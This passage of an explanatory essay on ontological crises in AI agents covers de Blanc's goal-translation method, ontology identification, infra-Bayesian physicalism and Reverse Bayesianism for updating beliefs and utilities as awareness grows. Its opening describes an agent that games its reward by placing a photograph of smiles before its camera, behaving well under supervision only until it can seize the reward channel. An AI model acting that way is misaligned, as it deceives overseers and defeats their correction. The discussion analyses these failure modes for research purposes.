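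AIXI cannot have an ontological crisis, because every program on its list outputs rewards. But de Blanc objects that the reward comes from an external system, which the agent may try to manipulate. Soares gives the example of an agent that is rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces. If it is good enough at maximizing reward, it will probably put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there. Human supervisors could withhold rewards when they catch the agent tampering, but Soares expects a capable agent to behave well only until it finds a way to take over the reward channel permanently.

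In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that a search program they had set to design an oscillating circuit found one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed the test but didn't do what they intended. Soares concludes that maximizing a reward achieves the real goal only if achieving that goal is the easiest way to get the reward, which nobody can guarantee.

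The objection seems decisive for anyone who wants an agent to change the world in a particular way, but it does not show that a goal about observations is incoherent.

### Translating the goal before the agent starts

De Blanc prefers to keep goals about the world. He expects that in practice an agent would have a probability distribution over many ontologies, perhaps all from one family that the programmer can describe concisely. The programmer would write a utility function for one concrete ontology, and an automatic procedure would translate it into all the others before the agent was switched on. The agent would then have a complete utility function, so if evidence moved it from one ontology to another, it would already have utilities for the new ontology's states.

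This is easy for the two corridor lengths. The agent's list has nine states, and the translation gives utility 1 to the right end of each corridor. De Blanc worked out a procedure for models with a finite number of states, based on matching how two models behave.

If the designers translate the agent's goal into every ontology in advance, they can inspect the results, and the agent never has to choose a new goal while it is running. But the translations need a common scale, because the agent will compare them whenever it is unsure which ontology is right. Suppose the translated utilities run from 0 to 1 in the classical model but only from 0 to 0.001 in the quantum one. An agent that is 99% sure of quantum physics could then gain up to 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 in expected utility by acting as if classical physics were true, but only about 0.001 by acting as if quantum physics were true.

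The larger difficulty is that Solomonoff's list is infinite and has no common structure. The article *Ontology identification*, which discusses how to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, describes an extreme case. A program might predict the agent's observations by simulating a huge universe in which an intelligent civilization evolves and works out the next bit. To find out how much diamond this program implies, a translator would have to find the civilization and decode its thoughts, which would help only if the civilization had estimated the amount of diamond in the agent's world. De Blanc's proposal is therefore more promising for a limited family of models than for all programs.

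### Finding diamonds in a program

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use the term "ontology identification" for the general task of finding, inside a model of the world, the ontology in which a goal is stated. They also ask which kinds of model make this possible.

The standard test case is diamond, because it has a precise definition. Soares scores an agent by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms and adding up the count over time. Even with this definition, we may not know how a program represents atoms, or the program may use quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects. Soares thinks it plausible that any detailed and accurate model of our world has some part that corresponds roughly to atoms, but expects the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases.

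Carbon-14 is one such case. Once an agent's model includes neutrons, the agent can distinguish ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which has two more neutrons but makes the same chemical bonds. The original goal doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. *Ontology identification* points out that this is partly a decision about what to value, so no amount of skill at reading programs would settle it.

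The article's most developed suggestion is to shorten the list by having the agent consider only models written in a language of objects, categories and causes. The agent's designers could then look for the category that matches a description of diamond, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Such a language can still have an explanation for every computable series of observations. But the best model in it may be a simulation of some other program, and then the designers would again be unable to find the diamonds in the model.

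Another suggestion is for the agent to ask its programmers about unclear cases. That helps only if the agent can still identify its programmers. If its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, it may have the same trouble identifying programmers as it has identifying diamonds.

The problem also arises without any new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would often find more efficient ways to represent things, and each could disconnect a goal from the old representation. *Ontology identification* predicts that this will happen long before an AI discovers anything beneath quantum fields. Soares regards ontology identification as an open problem, and de Blanc's paper as a preliminary examination of it.

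### The agent that never leaves its ontology

In a forum discussion of how ontological crises might go wrong, a commenter argued that an agent cannot have one if its designers specify its prior and utility function in the same ontology, because it can never abandon that ontology. When it encounters new physics, it will either become more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, model the new physics in the old terms. Its utility function will still apply in both cases, though perhaps no longer to what the designers meant.

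The four-place corridor agent that blames its motors is an example of the confused kind. *Ontology identification* works through an example of the other kind, which it calls AIXI-atomic. This agent's list contains only universes made of classical atoms, each with a single computer that runs the agent. A fixed rule translates the simulated light hitting the agent's camera into observations. The agent's utility function counts diamonds.

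Now the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. No classical universe produces them directly, but classical atoms can form a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis on the list that fits is therefore that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates a quantum world and controls the camera's input.

This hypothesis predicts well, though it sounds absurd. Suppose the quantum program takes 1,200 bits and the description of the surrounding classical universe and its machine takes another 5,000. By the loss bound, the agent's total loss over its whole existence exceeds that of the quantum program by at most 6,200 × 0.69, or about 4,300. In the long run, its predictions are about as good as a quantum physicist's. But the agent is trying to increase the number of diamonds in the classical universe outside the machine, and that universe does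 not exist. According to the article, it is unclear what the agent would do.

An agent that believed in quantum physics could behave the same way. If it assigned the same utility to every quantum universe, whatever happened there, those universes would not affect how it ranked its actions. Its choices would depend only on universes made of classical atoms, which it would consider very unlikely.

The commenter's argument is sound if the agent changes its beliefs only by conditioning, which keeps the total probability of the old list at 1, and if its utility function covers every state on that list. De Blanc's four-place agent fails the first condition because it somehow comes to believe a model that was not on its list. An agent that lists all programs but has utilities only for the atomic ones fails the second, and evidence can lead it to favor programs for which it has no goal.

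An agent that follows de Blanc's proposal for translating in advance meets both conditions. It therefore cannot have an ontological crisis, but it also cannot discover that the translation was bad. Its designers have to get the translation right beforehand or give themselves some way to correct it.

### A goal about computations

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* uses computations, rather than observations, as what all the hypotheses have in common. Each hypothesis covers both the results of computations and the physical states of the world, and the kinds of physical state can differ between hypotheses. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries out.

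In this theory, a universe runs a computation if its physical state depends on the result. If 7 × 8 were 54, a calculator working out that product would display something different, but a stone would look the same. To apply this test, the agent can't reduce its uncertainty about the results of computations to a single probability. The theory therefore uses sets of probability distributions as hypotheses, and the agent judges an act by its worst expected result within the set. With ordinary probabilities, the test would count more or less every program as running.

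The utility function then refers to which computations run and what they produce. These terms apply in both classical and quantum hypotheses, so the goal stays defined when the physics changes. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that an agent's preferences need not be a function over complete physical worlds. A reviewer of that post agrees that ontology is a problem for such functions, but cites infra-Bayesian physicalism as a solution that keeps a utility function.

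The original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism imposes a restriction called monotonicity, under which an agent can never count running an additional computation as making things worse. Many people would rather that nobody ran a simulation of a mind in agony, but such an agent could not share that preference. Reviewing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after it appeared, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every known solution "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". Kosoy has since proposed a different condition on hypotheses that does not imply monotonicity.

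Even without monotonicity, the theory suits some goals better than others. If a mind is a computation, a goal about the welfare of minds keeps its meaning under any physics. A diamond is not obviously a computation, so someone who wants diamonds would first have to restate the goal in terms of computations, which is again a translation problem.

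## How beliefs should carry over to a new state space

An agent that has not listed every theory beforehand will sometimes have to move its probabilities from an old list of states to a new one, and conditioning does not tell it how. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the best-known alternative, and the *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2013. Their rule, also called Reverse Bayesianism, is that awareness growth should leave the probability ratios among the old possibilities unchanged. For any two old states A and B with positive probability,

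P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose you care only about the genre of tonight's film and give "thriller" 0.6 and "comedy" 0.4. Then it occurs to you that the film may be a drama, and you give that 0.2. The other two genres have to share the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so "thriller" gets 0.48 and "comedy" 0.32. In general, if the added states get a total probability of δ, each old state s ends up with

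P_new(s) = (1 − δ) · P(s)

The name fits because conditioning undoes the change. If you later learn that the film is not a drama, you divide the remaining probabilities by 0.8 and get back the original 0.6 and 0.4.

In a refinement, the old states still cover every case, so δ is zero. The probabilities of each old state's finer versions add up to that state's original probability.

### The choices behind the rule

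Karni and Vierø derive the rule from a person's preferences among acts. In their model, a state specifies what each available act would lead to. A person can discover a new consequence, which adds states, or a new act, which splits the old states. They can also discover that a familiar act may have a familiar consequence they had thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that the water bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. Someone who learns of such a link assigns positive probability to states they had given zero probability, which conditioning does not allow.

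Within each state space, the person obeys the usual axioms of expected utility. For new consequences, the awareness consistency axiom connects the old and new spaces. If two acts have the same results as each other in every added state, the person must still prefer whichever one they preferred before the discovery. A similar axiom covers new acts. Karni and Vierø also assumed that a person's ranking of lotteries with known odds stays the same, but Dominiak and Tserenjigmid later showed that this follows from the other axioms.

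The cinema example shows how awareness consistency keeps the ratios of probabilities the same. Suppose one ticket is worth 2 units of utility to you if the film is a thriller, another is worth 3 units if it is a comedy, and each is worth nothing otherwise. You are indifferent between them, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Both are worth nothing if the film is a drama, so by the axiom you must still be indifferent once you have thought of dramas. So 2 × P_new(thriller) = 3 × P_new(comedy), and the ratio of thriller to comedy is still 3 to 2.

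Given the other axioms, awareness consistency is equivalent to the ratio rule, so it offers little independent support for the rule. Anyone who thinks a new possibility can shift the odds between two old ones will reject both.

### What the old ratios leave open

The rule doesn't determine the 0.2. If you had given drama 0.5, the rule would also have allowed 0.3 for "thriller" and 0.2 for "comedy". We can count how much the rule leaves open in the version of the example with two languages and two genres, which starts with four states. A distribution over n states has n − 1 independent numbers, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

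| What happens | Rule | States afterwards | Numbers to settle | Fixed by the rule | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You learn that the film is in German | conditioning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| You think of dramas | Reverse Bayesianism | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| You think of hard and easy language | Reverse Bayesianism | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Reverse Bayesianism allows infinitely many posteriors for a given prior and a longer list of possibilities, whereas conditioning a prior on evidence with positive probability gives exactly one.

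Karni and Vierø deny that this is a serious limitation, because Bayesian theory doesn't specify the prior either, and in both theories the missing probabilities can be inferred from a person's preferences. This is a reasonable defence of a theory that describes choices, but it is less helpful to an agent deciding what to believe. A Bayesian needs a prior only once, whereas this agent needs new probabilities each time its list of possibilities grows.

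Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that assuming act independence would fill the gap. Under this assumption, the result of one act is statistically independent of the results of the others. Suppose there are two cinemas, each showing a thriller or a comedy, so there are four states. Once you think of dramas, there are nine. You then give a drama probability 0.2 at the first cinema and 0.1 at the second. Under act independence, the four old states keep 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the probability in their old ratios, and the state with dramas at both cinemas gets 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If you previously gave a thriller at the second cinema probability 0.5, the state with a drama at the first and a thriller at the second gets 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09. The same method gives the probabilities of the other three new states, so you have to choose only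 two probabilities instead of five.

Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the person learns those two numbers in making the discovery. The independence assumption also fails in many cases. They think it plausible that fracking contaminates groundwater independently of whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. But the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is, so the person also needs to know the correlation. For example, suppose you think the one cinema you know has a 0.6 probability of showing a thriller, then you discover a second cinema and assign it the same probability. If the two are independent, the probability that both show thrillers is 0.36. If one company books the films for both and the correlation is 0.5, the probability is 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.48.

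### When a new possibility changes the odds

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities need not stay the same. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then suggests a possibility you had not considered, that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You now think an affair is less likely relative to warm friendship, and that does not seem irrational.

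A defender can reply that the proposition "they are warm friends" has changed. Suppose you gave an affair a probability of 0.8 and warm friendship 0.2. If "warm friends" meant "warm friends with no party to plan", then "warm friends planning a party" is an additional state. If you give the new state 0.5, the old states shrink to 0.4 and 0.1, which keeps their ratio at 4 to 1. The two kinds of warm friendship now have a combined probability of 0.6.

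Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply ad hoc, because from your own point of view you are asking the same question before and after. Mahtani adds that if every growth in awareness produced a new set of propositions, the rule would have no content. The reply protects the rule for complete states. Karni and Vierø proposed the rule for that setting, and Steele and Stefánsson allow that it may be defensible there. But the reply gives you little help with the question you care about, because the ratio of affair to friendship could be anything from 4 to 1 down to nearly zero, depending on how much probability the party gets.

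Their example from physics is the speed of light. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether every observer would measure it as 300,000 km/s or whether the result would vary with the observer's speed, but they had never considered special relativity. When they became aware of the theory and then accepted it, their relative confidence in the two answers changed.

Another reply is that the physicists' awareness grew first, with the ratios intact, and they learned something afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson object that in their own examples the second step would be a spontaneous change that is hard to justify. That seems right where nothing new has been observed, but the physicists accepted relativity partly because of evidence, so the two-step description fits their case fairly well.

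The surprise party fits it too if you can reconsider old evidence, as in open-minded Bayesianism. Suppose that before you saw your partner at the house, you gave an affair a probability of 0.05 and friendship 0.95. You thought a secret visit that evening had a probability of 0.2 if they were having an affair and 0.002 if they were friends. Seeing the visit raised the probability of an affair to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0019), or 84%. When you think of the party, you raise the probability of a visit between friends to 0.02, and the probability of an affair drops to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.019), or 34%. The ratio between your original priors stays the same, but you had to revise how likely the visit was if they were friends, and no rule determined the new value.

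Some discoveries also rule out old states. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, describe an injured athlete who thinks that if he takes a painkiller, he is equally likely to compete next month or next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, so if he takes it he will certainly miss next month and may never compete again. They modify the rule to preserve ratios only among old states that remain possible. Only one remains possible here, so there is no ratio to preserve, and the rule doesn't limit how he divides his probability between competing next year and never competing again.

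Karni and colleagues also point out that adding states and then ruling some out can lead to the same final probabilities as doing both at once. Doing them separately matters if the athlete has to decide whether to take the drug after the first step but before the second. At that point he has considered that he might never compete again but still hopes to be ready next month, and he might take the drug.

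Economists still use the modified form. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025), a buyer who has not thought of all the costs a contractor might face hears about more of them from the contractor. The contractor's decision to mention them is evidence about its costs, so the buyer preserves probability ratios only among the cost levels that this evidence does not rule out.

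### Why there may be nothing to hold fixed

The case of the simple-minded cinema owner is harder for the rule than the party case is, because it refines the old states without adding any beside them. Suppose you give "thriller" a probability of 0.6 before you think of the difficulty of the language. Afterwards you give "easy" 0.8, and you give "thriller" 0.8 if the language is easy and 0.4 if it is hard. The probability of a thriller is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, although the rule requires it to stay at 0.6. You could adjust the other numbers to restore the 0.6, but it is not obvious why the 0.6 should take priority over your opinions that the owner is simple-minded and that thrillers tend to use easy language, which are also old.

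Steele and Stefánsson consider whether a weaker principle, which they call Awareness Rigidity, might survive. Let T* be the proposition in the new space that covers just what the old list covered. The principle is then

P_new(A | T*) = P(A)

When you think of dramas, T* is "thriller or comedy", and 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, as required. The principle also allows for the surprise party if T* excludes the party. In a refinement, however, T* covers the whole new space, so every old proposition must keep its probability, and the cinema owner is again a counterexample. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether it can be rational to violate the principle in an expansion.

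Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change when awareness grows. Conditioning holds fixed whatever the evidence does not directly affect, but a new basic proposition changes every possibility on the list, so any old belief might depend on it. This doesn't show that every old belief should change, and they still think the ratio of two propositions' probabilities should stay the same when the new proposition is irrelevant to the comparison. But the agent has to judge what is relevant before it can apply this rule.

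### Two cases with the same numbers

Mahtani argues that no formal restriction of this kind will work, and gives two cases to show it. In the first, the guest in Bob's flat gives 0.5 each to the landlord and Bob being the singer, and therefore 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". If "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep their 1:1 ratio, a second tenant can only get probability zero. Limiting the rule to propositions that exclude each other doesn't help, because the landlord and "a tenant" must then stay equal at 0.5 each, as must the landlord and Bob, which again leaves nothing for anyone else.

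In the second case, someone is about to toss a coin that you know is fair. You believe such coins always have a lion on the tails side, so you assign probability 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then you realise that some have Stonehenge there instead. The table gives one sensible response to each discovery.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | not considered | 0.2 |
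| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tails with Stonehenge | not considered | 0.2 |

The guest keeps the ratio between the landlord and Bob, and becomes more confident that the singer is a tenant. With the coin, you keep the ratio between heads and tails, and only the lion loses probability. Yet the old probabilities and the logical relations are the same in both cases. Steele and Stefánsson had earlier proposed that the rule should apply to two propositions if the new one is incompatible with both. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so they would have to stay equally likely. Giving Stonehenge any probability would then make tails more likely than heads for a fair coin.

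Mahtani thinks the cases differ because you already had attitudes, perhaps unconsciously, towards the possibilities you had not considered. A simpler explanation for the coin case is that you gave tails 0.5 because you know the coin is fair, whatever picture the tails side might have. The guest's 0.5 came from counting the people who might be in the shower. Either way, a rule that uses only the old probabilities and logical relations cannot distinguish the cases.

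Roussos replies more constructively that the agent should apply the ratio rule only after matching propositions in the new space with old ones. For example, the guest could match the old possibility of a tenant singing with "Bob is singing", and you could match the old possibility of a lion with "tails". Preserving the ratios between matched propositions then gives the right result in both cases. Roussos's model leaves the choice of matches open, but Roussos recommends choosing conservatively, without disturbing the agent's earlier reasoning about how its possibilities are structured. Roussos works this out for a special case. The proposal makes the rule usable again, but much of the judgement now lies in choosing the matches. Matching also does not seem to help with the cinema owner, since "thriller" has an obvious counterpart on the refined list and its probability still changes.

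### Whether the arguments for conditioning still apply

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) examines what six established arguments for conditioning would require when awareness grows. All six support the same rule for responding to new evidence, but they support three different rules for awareness growth.

According to two of the arguments, an agent should adopt the updating plan that it expects to have the best practical results or the greatest accuracy. To identify that plan, the agent needs probabilities for the things it might learn. It has none for the ways its awareness might grow, because an agent that considers a particular new possibility is already aware of that possibility. These arguments therefore do not constrain the new probabilities.

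Two others require the old probability of each proposition to be a weighted average of the probabilities the agent might move to. This requirement constrains very little. Suppose you assign probability 1/2 to your friend Jan being on the left. You could plan to drop to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to rise to 7/12 if you come to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. Nothing justifies either change, but they average to 1/2, so the plan is allowed.

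In the last two arguments, the agent uses its old probabilities to judge which new ones would be best. In a refinement, keeping the old probabilities comes out best, so every old proposition retains its probability. In an expansion, the old probabilities don't cover all the cases, so the agent cannot calculate which new ones would be best.

Pettigrew thinks the result for refinements is too strict. Suppose you give probability 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. If you then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, you might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, since you would have done so if you had known of them from the start. This example is less persuasive than the coin, because by the same reasoning you could raise your probability that Jan is a liberal just by thinking of more kinds of liberal.

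More generally, Pettigrew argues that these arguments depend on the agent still accepting its old probabilities as a guide. Learning a fact rarely undermines those probabilities, because the agent had usually considered that it might learn that fact. Discovering a new possibility often does undermine them, because the agent realises that it set them with an incomplete list of possibilities in mind. Usually only related beliefs are affected. For example, realising that Jan might be a leftist gives you reason to reconsider your beliefs about Jan's politics, but not about how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

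Some constraints remain. If you keep a probability of 1/3 on each of the original three positions (liberal, centrist and conservative) after thinking of leftists, you will pay £1 each for three bets, one on each position, and each returning £3 if it wins. You break even if Jan holds one of those positions and lose £3 if Jan is a leftist. To avoid this, you have to give "leftist" some probability, but any amount above zero will do. Pettigrew concludes that awareness growth constrains belief considerably less than evidence does.

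One objection is that changing a probability without new evidence guarantees a loss of accuracy. Suppose you give rain a probability of 0.4 and later 0.6, and the penalty each time is the squared distance from the truth. The total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains, but it would have been only 0.50 if you had given 0.5 both times. Pettigrew replies that you can no longer choose your earlier probability by the time you reconsider. Staying at 0.4 is then better than moving to 0.6 if it stays dry, but worse if it rains.

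Some Bayesians would avoid the question by ignoring the old probabilities and letting the current evidence alone determine what to believe. One such rule requires the agent to spread its probability as evenly as the evidence allows. This rule gives a unique answer for each list, but the answer depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. With no evidence about Jan, the probability that Jan is a liberal is 1/3 on the list of three positions and 1/2 on the list of four, two of which are liberal.

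The constraints may be tighter on growth that an agent expects. In later work, Stefánsson and Steele argue that rationality puts surprisingly strict limits on how people can expect to respond when they predict that their awareness will grow. The averaging requirement gives some idea of why. If you were sure that whatever you thought of next would make a thriller more likely, you should already be more confident of a thriller. But that expectation would not tell you how to divide your probability once you had thought of drama, because you could have it without knowing what you would think of.

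## When a new state space leaves a goal undefined

Reverse Bayesianism and its rivals move probabilities to a new list of states, but they don't adapt the agent's utilities to that list. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book about deciding when one has not thought of every possibility, Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's ends as given. This is often harmless, because a person who thinks of a new possibility usually knows at once whether to welcome it. But a utility function assigns numbers only to the items on one list. Whether it can still guide the agent after a change depends on how the list changed and how the goal was stated.

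### One old number, many new ones

Suppose you gave "French thriller" a utility of 6. Then it occurs to you that the French may be easy, with probability 3/4, or hard, with probability 1/4. If your overall opinion of French thrillers stays the same, the utilities of the two versions have to average 6:

3/4 · u(easy) + 1/4 · u(hard) = 6

Infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy this. Suppose an evening at home has a utility of 4, and a friend tells you that tonight's film is a French thriller in difficult French.

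| Easy French | Hard French | What you do tonight |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | go |
| 7 | 3 | stay at home |
| 8 | 0 | stay at home |
| 5 | 9 | go |

The eight states need eight utilities, but the four old ones supply only four such equations, so four numbers remain open. Copying each old utility to both versions of its state, as in the first row, keeps the goal defined. But you chose the 6 before you had thought about difficulty, so it gives you no reason to prefer the first row to the others.

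London and Mohseni loosen the constraint further. In their model, thinking about an option in more detail can change your opinion of the whole as well as of its parts. They require only that your present utility equal the expected value of your utility after reflection. If you think your utility for French thrillers is equally likely to end up at 5 or 7, a present utility of 6 meets this requirement, even though you know it will turn out to be off by 1.

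They also prove that an agent who is unsure how its best option will divide can expect to gain by dividing it, ignoring any time or effort the reflection takes. Suppose an act has a utility of 6, and you expect to find that one way of doing it is worth 8 and another is worth 4, but you don't yet know which is which. If you act without reflecting, you are equally likely to do it either way, so you can expect 6. If you reflect first, you can choose the better way and get 8. You gain the extra 2 only if you can choose between the versions. The arborist and the baker could do that when they divided the orange, but you can't choose the language of the film.

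### States that never had a utility

In an expansion, the new states were not part of any old state, so no average constrains their utilities. Suppose a thriller is worth 6 to you and a comedy 2, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Going to the cinema has an expected utility of 4.4, which is better than the 4 you would get at home. Then you think of dramas, give them a probability of 0.2, and keep the old ratio between the other genres. If d is the utility of a drama, going is now worth

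0.48 × 6 + 0.32 × 2 + 0.2 × d = 3.52 + 0.2d

You should go only if d is more than 2.4, and your old utility function does not contain d.

Sometimes the missing number, d, makes no difference. If you are choosing between the early and late showings of the same film, it is equally likely to be a drama at both. If you would also enjoy it as much at either time, d cancels out of the comparison.

Whether a goal becomes undefined also depends on how it was stated. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist in Australia who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She can release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, or continue to have people uproot it by hand. She has considered whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not that the moth might become a pest itself and eat native plants. If her utility function is a table with one number for "cactus eradicated"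 and another for "cactus thriving", it has no entry for the new outcome. If her goal is "as few weeds and pests as possible", it already covers the moth, and a plague of moths is a bad outcome. But that goal does not determine whether a country with the moth and no cactus is better than one with the cactus and no moth.

London and Mohseni treat discovering a new act as splitting a catch-all act. The catch-all act's old utility is a poor guide to the utility of any particular part of it, and a catch-all for unlisted theories has a similar limitation.

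### Which goals survive a replacement

After a replacement, the old utilities belong to states that are no longer on the list. The agent has to decide what corresponds to them before it can evaluate anything, unless its goal depends only on a distinction that both lists draw. Suppose the old utility of a state depends only on the answer to some question, so that u(s) = v(d(s)), where d(s) is the answer in state s and v is the value of that answer. If every new state also settles the question, with d′(s′) as the answer, the agent can use

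u′(s′) = v(d′(s′))

An engineer who wants a boiler's thermometer to read between 80 and 90 degrees can keep that goal when switching from caloric theory to molecular theory, because both theories allow for thermometer readings. Goals about the agent's own observations survive in the same way. By contrast, someone who wants to store as much caloric as possible must first decide what counts as caloric in the molecular theory. Thermal energy is the obvious candidate, but friction can produce thermal energy from motion, whereas caloric was supposed to be conserved.

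An agent faces an ontological crisis when it gives some probability to states that have no utility under its old goal or under any correspondence it accepts between the old states and the new ones. The crisis affects its behaviour only if the missing utilities could change how it ranks its actions.

### Values in high-level models

Physicists have replaced their account of matter several times without making people unsure what they want. Demski and Garrabrant offer an explanation. An agent much smaller than its world needs high-level models, which describe the world in terms of things like tables and chairs. Everything people value seems to exist only in such models. Because people never defined their values in terms of atoms or quarks, they can keep those values when their theory of those particles changes radically.

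A carpenter who accepted quantum mechanics in 1930 could still want a chair that didn't wobble, because that goal didn't depend on a theory of atoms. The agent in de Blanc's physics example has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms, so a new physics can leave that goal undefined. If its designer had defined the goal in terms of thermometers, the agent could have changed its physics as easily as the engineer with the boiler did.

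This explanation works only if the agent keeps its high-level model. Demski and Garrabrant note that models at different levels do not line up perfectly and may seriously contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, since everyone understands that a high-level model is an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. In a footnote, they say they would also like to explain what happens to values when the high level itself changes radically, but they leave this question open.

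A new state space can leave a goal undefined even without new physics. Someone who wants above all to survive probably assumes that each person has at most one future. If a machine made two exact copies of a person and destroyed the original, even knowing the position of every atom would not settle whether that person had survived once, twice or not at all.

### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc proposes a mechanical way to translate a goal. It applies to finite state models such as the corridor. Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The map may be uncertain, so for each new state j it gives a probability φᵢⱼ to each old state i. The new utility of j is then the average

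u′(j) = Σᵢ u(i) · φᵢⱼ

The difficulty is in choosing φ. De Blanc requires it to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labeled. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly one to one. De Blanc reasons that both models describe the same reality, so both should resemble it and therefore each other.

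To make this precise, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones and writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. The agent should be able to start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about the signals. The maps minimize the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

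Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here x runs over the two actions, Tˣ is the movement matrix for action x, A is the signal matrix, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the sum of the divergences between corresponding columns of two matrices. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two signal terms, which makes the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. The terms shown here follow the description that accompanies the formula.

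For the change from four places to five, de Blanc searched by hill climbing, which starts with random maps, changes them slightly, and keeps any change that reduces the mismatch. The search can stop at a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists, and it did find several such solutions. This table shows the map from the best of 10 runs, and the last two columns show what that map does to two different goals.

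| New place | Old places it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third of four places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal "stand at the right end" keeps its meaning, since only the new right end maps to the old one. De Blanc considers this the intuitive answer but allows that, on a more strained reading, the agent might stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than it expected.

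The method divides the middle place almost evenly between the old second and third places because of how it scores errors. Suppose the middle mapped entirely to the old third place. To predict the result of "move right", the agent would go from the old third place to the old right end, then translate this back as the new right end. The true result is the new fourth place, which would get almost no probability, so the divergence would be very large. Mapping the middle entirely to the old second place would cause the same problem for "move left". An even division gives the true result a probability of about 0.36 in both directions, which is poor but avoids a very large divergence.

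De Blanc observes that mapping from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, but this is much less true in the middle of the corridor than at the ends. After mapping the new third place to the other model and back, the agent gives it a probability of only 0.276, less than it gives to either neighbour. The method is also too slow for large models, and it does not cover a change of sensors, models with different time steps, or continuous models.

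### Why evidence does not choose the translation

The method translates the goal "stand in the third of four places" to a longer corridor by giving the new third place a utility of 0.496 and the new fourth place a utility of 1. The old third place was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, these descriptions refer to different places, so the original goal doesn't determine which one the agent should prefer.

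| What the goal is taken to mean | New third place | New fourth place |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps from the left end | 1 | 0 |
| One step from the right end | 0 | 1 |
| De Blanc's map | 0.496 | 1 |

Suppose the agent is at the new third place and a move subtracts 0.6 from its utility. If it wanted to be two steps from the left end, it is already there. If it wanted to be one step from the right end, it should move, because it gains 1 and loses only 0.6. With de Blanc's map, it gains only 0.504 by moving, so it stays.

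The agent could not learn from any signal in the corridor which of these utility functions to adopt. All three are paired with the same five-place model, so any given observation has the same probability under each. If the agent treated them as rival hypotheses, each observation would multiply their probabilities by the same factor, and the ratios would stay the same however many observations it made.

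A note from the designer explaining the goal might help, but an agent would have a reason to follow the note only if it already wanted to do what the designer meant. That agent would have a different goal from the start, one that refers to the designer's intentions as well as to places.

De Blanc's criterion does choose a translation, the one that best preserves predictions, but this is only a convention, though a reasonable one. The 0.496 measures how well the old third place substitutes for the new one when the agent predicts its movements, and the agent then treats that number as how much it wants to be there. De Blanc also judges the result by whether it agrees with intuition, so intuition is the standard, and the divergence is a way to extend it to models too unfamiliar for anyone to have intuitions about.

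### Concepts that are sure to carry over

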